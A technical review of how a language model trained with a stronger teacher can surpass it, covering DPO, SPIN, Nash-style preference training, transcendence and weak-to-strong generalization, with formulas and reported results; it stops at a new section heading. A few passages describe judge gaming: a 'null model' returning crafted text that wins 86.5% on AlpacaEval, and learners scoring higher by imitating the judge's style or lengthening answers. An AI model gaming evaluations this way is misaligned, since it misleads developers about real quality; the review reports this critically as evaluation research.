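# Learning from a stronger policy until the learner surpasses it: the principle and its guarantees in preference optimisation

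## The principle, its setting, and what it means to surpass a teacher

Developers of language models often train one model with the help of a stronger one. The stronger model may write answers for the weaker one to copy, or pick the better of two answers. Training usually runs in rounds, each starting from the model that the previous round produced. In a number of experiments, the weaker model has surprisingly surpassed the stronger one, and some training methods now aim for this from the start. Their principle is to learn from a stronger policy, keep comparing the learner with it, and continue without it once it is no longer better than the learner.

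In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a policy is a model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability, given the prompt. The stronger policy is the teacher, and the policy in training is the learner. Papers also call the teacher an expert, guide or oracle, and the learner a student.

The wording of the principle comes from two papers with rather different methods. Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, let a second model, the guide, complete sentences the learner had begun, and described the guide as "an expert to imitate and surpass eventually". The guide did not have to be optimal, and theirs was a fine-tuned version of the learner's own base model. Their stated goal was to earn a higher reward with its help, not to reproduce the guide. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*,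 trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GPT-4-Turbo's preferences between answers, some of which GPT-4-Turbo had written. They concluded that it is imperative to "allow the student to become the teacher", meaning that the training data should include comparisons in which the learner's answer beats the teacher's.

"Imitate and surpass" is a goal for the end of training, while "allow the student to become the teacher" is a rule about what goes into the data. A method can follow the rule without reaching the goal. In the largest run by Rosset and colleagues, the learner's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from about 7% to about 34% over six rounds, which is a large gain, but the learner still lost roughly two comparisons in three.

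*RetireOPD* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns the whole principle into a procedure. It trains a learner on both the reward for finishing a task and how closely the learner's word choices match a teacher's. Every few steps, the program checks whether the gap between the two policies has stopped shrinking and whether the learner succeeds at least 90% as often as the teacher. When both conditions hold, it drops the teacher and continues training on reward alone. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text, a learner with 3 billion parameters finished at 93.8% success, against 79.7% for its teacher, although the teacher had task hints that the learner never saw.

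Writers on the subject tend to conflate three claims: that each round beats the last, that the learner matches the best policy available to it, and that the learner beats its teacher. The 34% figure shows how much these claims can differ, since a learner may improve round after round and still stay below its teacher. If the teacher is one of the available policies, matching the best of them guarantees only that the learner does at least as well as the teacher.

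### Preferences, scores and a running example

$\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. A policy includes how the model samples its words. Chang and colleagues' guide used nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely next words, so the same network without that rule is strictly a different policy.

A judge compares two responses, $y$ and $y'$, to the same prompt $x$. The judge may be a person, a language model, or a reward model (a network that scores each response). The preference function $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$. Since $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$ and $\mathcal{P}(y' \succ y \mid x)$ add up to one, the preference function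 equals one half when a response is compared with itself.

Most methods assume more than this. In the Bradley-Terry model each response has a score $r(x,y)$, and preference depends only on the difference in scores:

$$\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The assumption is stronger than it looks. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) points out that if a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, the model requires the judge to prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778. The model also rules out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Yet Munos and colleagues show that a population can have cyclic preferences even when each person's preferences are consistent.

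The following example uses the Bradley-Terry model, and later sections use it for their calculations. One prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, with scores 0, 1 and 2. The judge prefers b to a, and c to b, with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.731$, and c to a with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.881$. The teacher mostly gives b and the learner mostly gives a, but each gives c, the best response, only one time in ten.

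| Response | Score | Teacher's probability | Learner's probability | Chance of beating the teacher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.300 |
| b | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.523 |
| c | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.738 |

The last column averages over the teacher's possible answers. For a, the average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.269 + 0.1 × 0.119 = 0.300, where the three terms correspond to the teacher answering a, b and c, respectively.

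The win rate of one policy against another averages once more, over the first policy's own responses and over prompts. With $\rho$ for the distribution of prompts,

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{x} \rho(x) \sum_{y}\sum_{y'} \pi(y\mid x)\,\pi'(y'\mid x)\,\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x).$$

For a single prompt, this win rate is the matrix product $\pi^\top P\,\pi'$ in the notation of *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), where $P$ is the table of preferences between responses and each policy is a column of probabilities. In the example, the learner's starting win rate against its teacher is 0.6 × 0.300 + 0.3 × 0.523 + 0.1 × 0.738 ≈ 0.411, or about 41%. The learner could raise this to at most 73.8%, by always answering c. It cannot reach 100% because the judge is noisy and the teacher sometimes answers c too.

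A Nash policy, or minimax winner, is a policy against which no other policy in its class has a win rate above one half. Here, the policy that always answers c is a Nash policy. If the judge's preferences formed a symmetric cycle, no policy that always gave the same response would be one, and the Nash policy would give each of the three responses a third of the time.

### The penalised objective, the DPO loss and where the data come from

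Training that simply maximises a score tends to push a model towards odd responses on which the score is unreliable, so the usual objective charges for distance. The measure is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. It is not symmetric: from learner to teacher in the example it is 0.405, from teacher to learner 0.373. The KL-penalised objective is then

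$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the learner's own starting point. It is not the teacher, though research on learning to search does use "reference policy" in that sense.

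This problem has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 1$ and the learner as reference, the odds of $c$ against $a$ rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, from 1:6 to slightly better than even. Because the solution only reweights the reference policy, any response the reference policy gives zero probability stays at zero, however high its score.

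Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the solution round. Solved for the score, it reads $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from another. What remains expresses the judge's preference through the policy itself, and one can fit the policy straight to data in which $y_w$ is the preferred and $y_l$ the rejected response. The result is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

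$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a larger update for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. No separate reward model is necessary. The formula doesn't include the teacher, which can affect training only through the pairs, by writing some of the responses or choosing the winners. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a lower loss does not ensure a higher win rate, so a falling loss is poor evidence that the policy has surpassed the teacher.

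The DPO loss can be used with pairs from any source, so whose responses to train on is a separate choice. Rosset and colleagues distinguish three regimes. Offline training uses a fixed dataset and never samples from the learner. Purely on-policy training samples from the latest learner, updates it immediately and discards the samples. In batched on-policy training, the learner answers a large set of prompts and trains on those answers for many steps before generating new ones. Iterative DPO is batched training with the DPO loss. Rosset and colleagues concede that "on-policy" describes their own runs only loosely, since the batches also contain the teacher's answers.

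*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of updates between rounds of sampling from the learner while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model began at 47.4% on a test of 500 mathematics problems. Offline DPO raised this to 53.7%, and every variant that refreshed its samples, whether at every update or only every hundredth, reached between 57% and 59%. These results suggest that sampling from the learner during training helps a good deal, but that it need not happen at every step.

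Iterative methods also differ in their reference policy. Some keep the original model throughout, while others reset the reference to the current learner at the start of each round. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) did the latter in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* when they re-implemented the method of Rosset and colleagues. With a moving reference, the penalty limits how far the learner moves in each round but not how far it ends up from its starting point.

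### Three roles for a teacher

"Teacher" covers three jobs that need not go to the same model.

A teacher can write whole responses, or it can supply its probabilities for each next word of a text the learner has produced, as Yu and colleagues do in on-policy distillation. A teacher can also judge by ranking or scoring responses that others wrote, in which case the learner might never see the teacher's own answers. A teacher can also be the opponent in evaluation, the policy whose answers the trained learner has to beat.

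| Work | Writes answers | Judges in training | Opponent in evaluation | Judge in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, summarisation task | Fine-tuned model with nucleus sampling | Reward model fitted to human preferences | Reference summaries | Llama2-13B-chat |
| Rosset and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Tsai and colleagues, main runs | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4o |

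If the same model writes the example answers, picks the preferred answers and judges the final comparison, a learner can score higher by sounding like that model without answering any better. Tsai and colleagues name this as a limitation of their own reported gains.

Some evaluations compare the learner with its teacher only indirectly, by measuring how often each beats a common opponent. In the summarisation task of Chang and colleagues, the fine-tuned model behind the guide won 44.3% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and the best single-sample learner won 55.0%. A separate measurement is needed to tell whether the learner would beat the guide head to head. If preferences can be cyclic, the learner could lose that comparison despite its higher win rate against the reference summaries.

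Tsai and colleagues report a less clear case. In one run, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as the judge in training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the smaller model then won 47.5% of comparisons against GPT-4o, while the larger one won 39.9%. But on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for long answers, the larger model was slightly ahead, with 41.4% to the smaller model's 40.1%.

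### What counts as surpassing

A learner $\pi$ surpasses a teacher $\mu$, under a judge with preference function $\mathcal{P}$ and on a distribution of prompts $\rho$, when

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \mu) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The inequality has to be strict, because a perfect copy of the teacher scores exactly one half but does not surpass it. Munos and colleagues say that a policy "wins against" another at one half or more, which suits their search for a policy that no other policy beats.

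Zhang and Ranganath give a reason to base the definition on win rate. They asked which evaluations of a model are consistent with preference data without further assumptions, and set two conditions. With one prompt and one response from each side, the evaluation must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's response. It must also weight every prompt and response by how often it actually occurs. They proved that only win rates meet both conditions, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities. The result leaves open the choice of judge, prompts and opponent, so a claim to have surpassed a teacher is incomplete without all three.

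Whether a model's win rate exceeds 50% can depend on the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues evaluated the same offline-DPO model on AlpacaEval with two judges and found a length-controlled win rate of 53.2% with GPT-4-1106 and 38.3% with GPT-4o. The two judges broadly agreed on which training methods were better, so rankings of methods seem more reliable than any claim that a model wins more or less than half the time.

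Favourable comparisons during training are not enough either to show that a learner has surpassed its teacher. By the third round of the Llama run of Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o rated the learner's answers 0.26 points above its own on a scale from 0 to 6. The finished model was then compared with GPT-4o on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with GPT-4o again as judge. It won 388 comparisons, lost 416 and tied one, a win rate of 48.3% with a standard error of 1.8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from a draw. The original experiment, by Rosset and colleagues, had a wider gap between training scores and the final result. In the last of its three rounds, the learner's answers averaged 5.25 and the teacher's 4.59, yet the resulting policy won only about 25% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. Training and evaluation used different prompts and different judging tasks, since training involved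 scoring six answers side by side against a rubric and AlpacaEval involved choosing between two.

The win rate is an average over prompts, so a learner can surpass its teacher and still do worse on some of them. A learner that wins 80% of the time on half the prompts and 30% on the rest has surpassed its teacher with a win rate of 55%. The definition also covers tasks with a clear success or failure, if the judge prefers the policy that succeeds and counts equal outcomes as half a win each. The win rate is then one half plus half the difference in success rates. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model on ALFWorld with a larger one as its teacher. The teacher solved 68.9% of the tasks and the learner solved 82.8% at its peak, which gives a win rate of about 57%. They also trained a small Qwen model in the same way. At their peaks, both learners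 solved 57.4% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed, but they failed between 5% and 7% of the tasks that their teachers usually solved.

A policy can also surpass its teacher by scoring higher on average, which doesn't require winning most comparisons. Suppose the running example had a fourth response, d, with a score of 10, and a policy that answered a nine times in ten and d otherwise. Its average score would be 1.0, above the teacher's 0.9, but its win rate would be only 37%. This is possible because a single answer with a high enough score can raise the average by any amount, but can win at most one comparison.

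Scores on benchmarks that test something else may even fall as the win rate rises. In the three-round run of Rosset and colleagues, the learner's win rate rose from 7% to 25%, while its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 63.5% to 54.2%. In their larger run, the win rate rose from 17% to 34% between the second round and the sixth, while the score on MT-Bench, where a judge marks answers to 80 questions out of ten, fell from 7.42 to 6.97. The drop in mathematics is not very surprising, because they trained on general instructions and did not target mathematics. Even so, these results mean that a claim that a learner is better than its teacher needs to specify what it is better at.

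True quality, meaning what careful people would want from the answers, is even further removed, because a win rate inherits every fault of its judge. Tsai and colleagues ran no human study, and their Llama learner's answers grew from about 2,200 to 3,800 characters over training. They also cite an experiment in which a "null model" that returned the same specially crafted text to every prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, so by the definition given here it beat the benchmark's opponent under that judge and on those prompts.

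## Why copying a teacher usually stops at the teacher, and the exceptions

Copying is the simplest way to learn from a teacher. In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher $\mu$ writes a response to each prompt, and training raises the learner's probability of giving that response. The loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{copy}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\mu}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathcal{H}(\mu)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

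The first part, the entropy $\mathcal{H}$, measures how varied the teacher's responses are, and training the learner cannot change it. The second is the KL divergence from teacher to learner, which is zero only when the learner matches the teacher exactly. Neither part depends on how good the responses are.

The argument that a copy stops at its teacher rests on four premises. First, training rewards only agreement with the teacher. Second, the data come from one teacher, or from several whose answers appear in the same proportions on every prompt. Third, the learner has enough data and a flexible enough model to minimise the loss. Fourth, developers sample from the trained learner's probabilities without altering them. If all four hold and there is only one teacher, the learner matches the teacher's policy and so has a win rate of exactly 50% against it.

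An imperfect copy can in principle land on either side of 50%. Let $w(y)$ be the chance that response $y$ beats the teacher's answer, as in the last column of the running example's table. For a single prompt,

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\mu) - \tfrac12 = \sum_y \big(\pi(y)-\mu(y)\big)\,w(y).$$

A copy that gives *a* five percentage points less often than the teacher, and *c* five points more often, wins 52.2% of the time. With the opposite error it wins 47.8%. The loss penalises both errors, so a copy would improve on the teacher only by luck. This is rare on hard tasks, because there are many more ways to make a competent answer worse than to make it better. The formula also implies that the win rate differs from one half by at most the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one policy into the other, so the win rate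 of a close copy stays near one half.

### How copying errors grow with length

Behaviour cloning, as reinforcement learning researchers call plain copying, trains the learner only on situations that the teacher reached. One wrong choice can take the learner into a situation its data do not cover, where further mistakes become likelier. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, set out the standard bound, which Ross and Bagnell derived in 2010. Take a task of $H$ steps, each worth a reward between 0 and 1, and a teacher that always makes the same choice in the same situation. If the learner departs from that choice with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the teacher visits, its expected total reward $J(\pi)$ satisfies

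$$J(\mu) - J(\pi) \;\lesssim\; \min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors.

The square comes from assuming that the learner never recovers from an error. Its first error falls on step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and it then earns nothing for the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, summing over all steps gives an expected loss of 4.9 on a task of 100 steps and 368 on a task of 1,000 steps, which is about 75 times the loss for a task ten times as long. If each error forfeited only the reward for the step on which it occurred, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 1.

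DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, addresses the cause by changing where the data come from. The learner acts, the teacher labels each situation the learner reached with the action it would have taken, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. Suppose the learner disagrees with the teacher in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations the learner visits, and one wrong step adds at most $u$ to the loss if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Each of the $H$ steps then adds at most $\epsilon u$ to the loss, for a total of at most $u\epsilon H$. This bound grows linearly with $H$ when the teacher can recover from a mistake with little loss. When even the teacher cannot recover, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is again quadratic in $H$. The on-policy distillation of Yu and colleagues relies on the same idea.

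Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss grows with at least the square of the number of steps, $H$. For any learner given $N$ demonstrations, there is a task with $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible situations on which it loses at least on the order of $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$, even if it can query the teacher as DAgger does. Behaviour cloning achieves that rate when the teacher always makes the same choice in the same situation. The loss comes from situations that never came up in training, where the learner has to guess. If the learner knows in advance what each action leads to, the rate improves to $|\mathcal{S}|H^{3/2}/N$ or better. This applies to a language model writing text, since each new situation is the text so far plus one word. However, $|\mathcal{S}|$ then counts every possible text, so the result shows how losses grow with length but is useless for predicting their size.

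All of these bounds limit how far the learner can fall below the teacher, so at best they guarantee that it does no worse.

### Preference training that always favours the teacher

Switching from a copying loss to a preference loss does not help the learner surpass its teacher if the teacher's answer always counts as the better one. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, a method that works this way. Each round pairs an answer from an existing dataset with the current learner's answer to the same prompt, always labels the dataset's answer as preferred, and applies the DPO loss with the current learner as reference policy. Chen and colleagues describe the dataset's answers as human, but the source in their experiments was in practice a teacher model, because they used UltraChat, a collection of dialogues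 generated by OpenAI's models.

The outcome follows from reading the loss as a guessing game about which answer came from the teacher. Given two answers $y$ and $y'$, one from the teacher $\mu$ and one from the current learner $\pi_t$, the odds that $y$ is the teacher's are $\mu(y)\pi_t(y')$ to $\mu(y')\pi_t(y)$. The loss is smallest when the quantity inside the DPO formula's $\sigma$ equals the logarithm of those odds:

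$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')} = \log\frac{\mu(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \log\frac{\mu(y')}{\pi_t(y')}.$$

Solving for the new policy gives the update that Chen and colleagues proved,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\mu(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The update uses no score or judge, and it leaves the learner unchanged exactly when $\pi_t = \mu$. With $\beta = 1$ the learner becomes identical to the teacher in one round, and with a larger $\beta$ it gets there gradually. In the running example with $\beta = 2$, the learner's win rate against the teacher rises from 41.1% to 46.1%, 48.3% and 49.2% over three rounds, and it keeps approaching 50% without exceeding it.

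Once the learner has become a copy of the teacher, the labels no longer show which answer is better. The teacher's answer scores higher in 23% of pairs, the learner's scores higher in another 23%, and both give the same answer in the remaining 54%. SPIN still marks the learner's c as rejected whenever the teacher answered a or b. Rosset and colleagues avoid this by letting the judge decide which answer wins.

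Chen and colleagues showed that the teacher's distribution is a fixed point for a family of losses, provided the model class contains it (the realizability assumption). In experiments consistent with this result, their method, SPIN, raised a 7-billion-parameter model that had already copied UltraChat answers from 58.14 to 63.16 on a six-test average, while further plain copying added less than a point. So SPIN can extract more from the same answers than ordinary fine-tuning does. But its gains fell from 2.66 points in the first round to 1.32 in the second, and shrank towards zero by the fourth. Chen and colleagues accept that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the result.

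Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, placed SPIN within adversarial imitation learning, an older approach from robotics. In that approach, a reward player looks for a score that separates the teacher's behaviour from the learner's, while the policy player tries to remove the difference by raising its own score. In SPIN one network fills both roles, because the ratio of its new to its old probabilities serves as the score. Li and colleagues showed that the usual form of SPIN amounts to minimising a KL divergence between teacher and learner, and that a variant with a linear loss minimises their total variation distance.

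They also bounded how quickly such a game approaches equilibrium. After $K$ rounds, the distance from equilibrium is at most of order $(D+B)R_{\max}^2/\sqrt{K}$, where $D$ and $B$ limit the distances within the policy and reward classes and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward the reward player may assign. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many rounds. The theorem assumes the linear form and realizability, and it applies to the average of the policies over all rounds, whereas developers use the last one. SPIN puts no limit on $R_{\max}$, so the bound guarantees little for it. Li and colleagues designed a variant with bounded rewards, which did better in most of their tests. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 69.68 after plain copying (ordinary fine-tuning), 68.32 after three rounds of SPIN and 71.92 after three rounds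 of the new method.

Li and colleagues conclude that existing self-play methods have a "capacity ceiling" set by what they imitate. Their framework includes iterative DPO, but the judge's preferences define that method's target policy, which may be better than any teacher's. The teacher's level is the ceiling only when the teacher's responses are always labelled as better.

### Averaging out errors

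Developers often break the fourth premise, that the learner's probabilities are used unaltered. Language models have a temperature setting, and lowering it shifts probability towards the most likely responses until, at zero, the model always gives the most likely one. In the running example, a perfect copy of the teacher would always answer b at temperature zero and win 52.3% of the time. It would never answer c, but it would also never answer a, a mistake the teacher makes more often than it answers c.

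*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect with several teachers, called experts. A learner achieves transcendence if it earns a higher average reward than every expert behind its data. The paper shows that if each expert answers an equal share of every kind of prompt, a perfect copy has the average of their policies and so earns the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's. It also shows that sampling from the copy at a low enough temperature achieves transcendence if and only if always giving the copy's most likely answer earns a higher average reward than the best expert.

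This condition holds for a single expert whose only errors are spread evenly over all possible answers. It also holds for a group of specialists who are each perfect in one area and guess at random elsewhere, as long as the test covers at least two areas. Because the guesses are spread across the possible answers, the correct answer is the most likely one, and choosing it works like taking a majority vote. The condition fails when the teacher's most common answer is wrong. If the teacher in the running example gave answer a 50% of the time, b 40% and c 10%, a copy at temperature zero would always answer a and win only 37% of the time.

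To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the moves and the result of each game, without the board positions or the rules. The three models were trained on players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models played at around 1500, well above anyone in their data, but they surpassed their players only at low temperatures. The 1500 model did not surpass its players at any temperature.

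The gain came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move considered, but by more than 5 points in some positions. We would expect this if weak players usually make reasonable moves and blunder at different moments. Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity, because stronger players' moves varied less in the positions the researchers could compare. They say a player rated 1000 may resemble a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. That explanation is plausible, though it rests on three datasets.

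Low temperature gives the learner less of an advantage when the teacher is also a language model, because developers can lower the teacher's temperature too. In the running example, if both always answer b, they tie. Any advantage over a single teacher therefore depends on that teacher still sampling at random. Majority voting over many teachers is different, because no teacher could produce the vote alone. The learner then gains from the other teachers' knowledge, assuming that their errors don't coincide.

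In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to experts who share misconceptions. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts different parts of it, and trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on what the experts wrote. In the first experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but at temperature one its accuracy stayed near the experts' level.

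The second experiment dropped the premise that experts appear in the same proportions on every prompt. Here, experts wrote more often about what they knew. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. On a test split evenly between the fields each scores 60%, but a perfect copy of the combined text scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%, with no change of temperature. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues proved that transcendence of this kind requires

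$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_x$ is an expert's expected reward on prompt $x$ and $g$ is the share of the text on that prompt which the expert wrote. In words, the better expert on a topic has to be the one who writes more about it. In the experiments, accuracy came close to 100% with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The extra information lies in who chose to write about what.

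The hardest questions joined a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another, so no single expert could answer them. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on 80,000 joined facts that each stayed within one expert's field, got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which entities and relations occur together. Writing out the intermediate step raised this to over 60%, though Abreu and colleagues note that each step is then a fact that some expert already knew. They attribute the model's success without that step to its bias towards simple solutions, since one rule for joining facts is simpler than memorising every combination.

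### A learner that corrects its supervisor

Errors can also average out across prompts, without any change of temperature, if the learner cannot reproduce them one by one. This breaks the third premise. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, demonstrated it at OpenAI by reversing the usual arrangement, with a weak model as teacher and a much stronger one as learner. They first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, then used its predictions on new examples as labels for a large pretrained model. To show what was possible, they also trained the large model on correct labels. The measure is the share of the gap that the learner closes,

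$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{learner} - \text{teacher}}{\text{same model with correct labels} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the learner 75% and the model with correct labels 90%, the learner has recovered half the gap.

The learners beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language classification tasks they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest learners often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles the smallest teachers produced almost no gain, while closely matched teachers and learners sometimes recovered over 40%. Results were poorest on the task nearest to preference optimisation, predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, where the learner usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

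Burns and colleagues suggest that the teacher's labels only have to indicate which of the learner's pretrained abilities the task calls for, not convey a new skill. With unlimited data, the learner would eventually fit the labels perfectly, mistakes included, and lose its advantage. There were signs of this even within a single pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, though finding that point required the correct labels. Larger learners agreed less often with the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

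Adding a loss term that rewards the learner for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels, can strengthen the effect. When Burns and colleagues did this with the weakest teacher and the largest learner, the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term did not help everywhere, and it breaks the first premise because training no longer rewards only agreement with the teacher. Burns and colleagues also warn that pretraining data contain a great deal of human work on similar tasks, so the relevant abilities may have been unusually easy to draw out.

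Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out when such correction should happen. Their teacher was a rule that labelled a film review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. The rule mislabels a negative review that contains "incredible", but correctly labels a paraphrase that uses "horrible" instead. A learner that represents text by its meaning will tend to give both versions the same label, so it cannot copy the teacher's mistake on the original without also mislabelling the paraphrase. A learner that only counts words can copy the rule exactly, in which case it does no better than the teacher.

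Two conditions make this precise. The learner must be robust, meaning that it usually gives neighbouring examples such as paraphrases the same label. The data must also satisfy an expansion condition: any large enough set of correctly labelled examples must have many neighbours among the mislabelled ones, and a number $c$ measures how many. Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error rate within one class and $d$ the rate at which the learner disagrees with the teacher there. For a fully robust learner that fits the labels well enough, the theorem reduces to

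$$\text{learner's error} \;\le\; d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

If a learner corrected every mistake, $d$ would equal $\alpha$, and the bound would be below the teacher's error only if $c$ exceeded two thirds. In the film-review experiment, Lang and colleagues estimated $c$ at 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. The worst of five learners had an error of 4% on negative reviews, compared with the teacher's 11%, but 35% on positive reviews, compared with the teacher's 33%. The correction appeared where the theory predicted it, though the experiment tested only one dataset and one rule.

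*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces the expansion condition to "overlap" examples, which contain both an easy pattern that the weak model can use and a harder one that only the strong model can use. The weak model labels these examples correctly using the easy pattern, and the strong model learns to associate the harder pattern with those labels. It can then apply the harder pattern where the easy one is missing.

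A learner may be able to surpass its teacher without better representations. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies linear regression where the two have the same capacity and training rule, with no early stopping and no penalty on large weights. The learner is trained on new examples labelled by the teacher and takes the smallest weights that fit them. When there are more weights than examples, the learner keeps only the part of the teacher's solution that lies in the directions the examples span. It surpasses the teacher if the part it loses contained more error than signal.

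*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) similarly distinguishes bias (systematic error) from variance (error that depends on which examples the teacher was trained on). When variance dominates, a suitable learner can always achieve an error that falls faster than the teacher's as data and model size grow. The learner's added information is a preference for simpler solutions, which helps only if the truth is simpler than the teacher's mistakes.

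A learner can surpass its teacher by a wide margin. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied simple two-layer networks, where wider networks are stronger. For one class of targets, and under a simplifying assumption about the randomness, the learner's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the learner's about a hundredfold. Other targets and stopping times give a smaller gain or none. Medvedev and colleagues proved in 2025 that no learner in this setting can improve on the square, so a poor teacher still limits a learner that surpasses it.

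## Improving on a teacher by estimating the value of its actions

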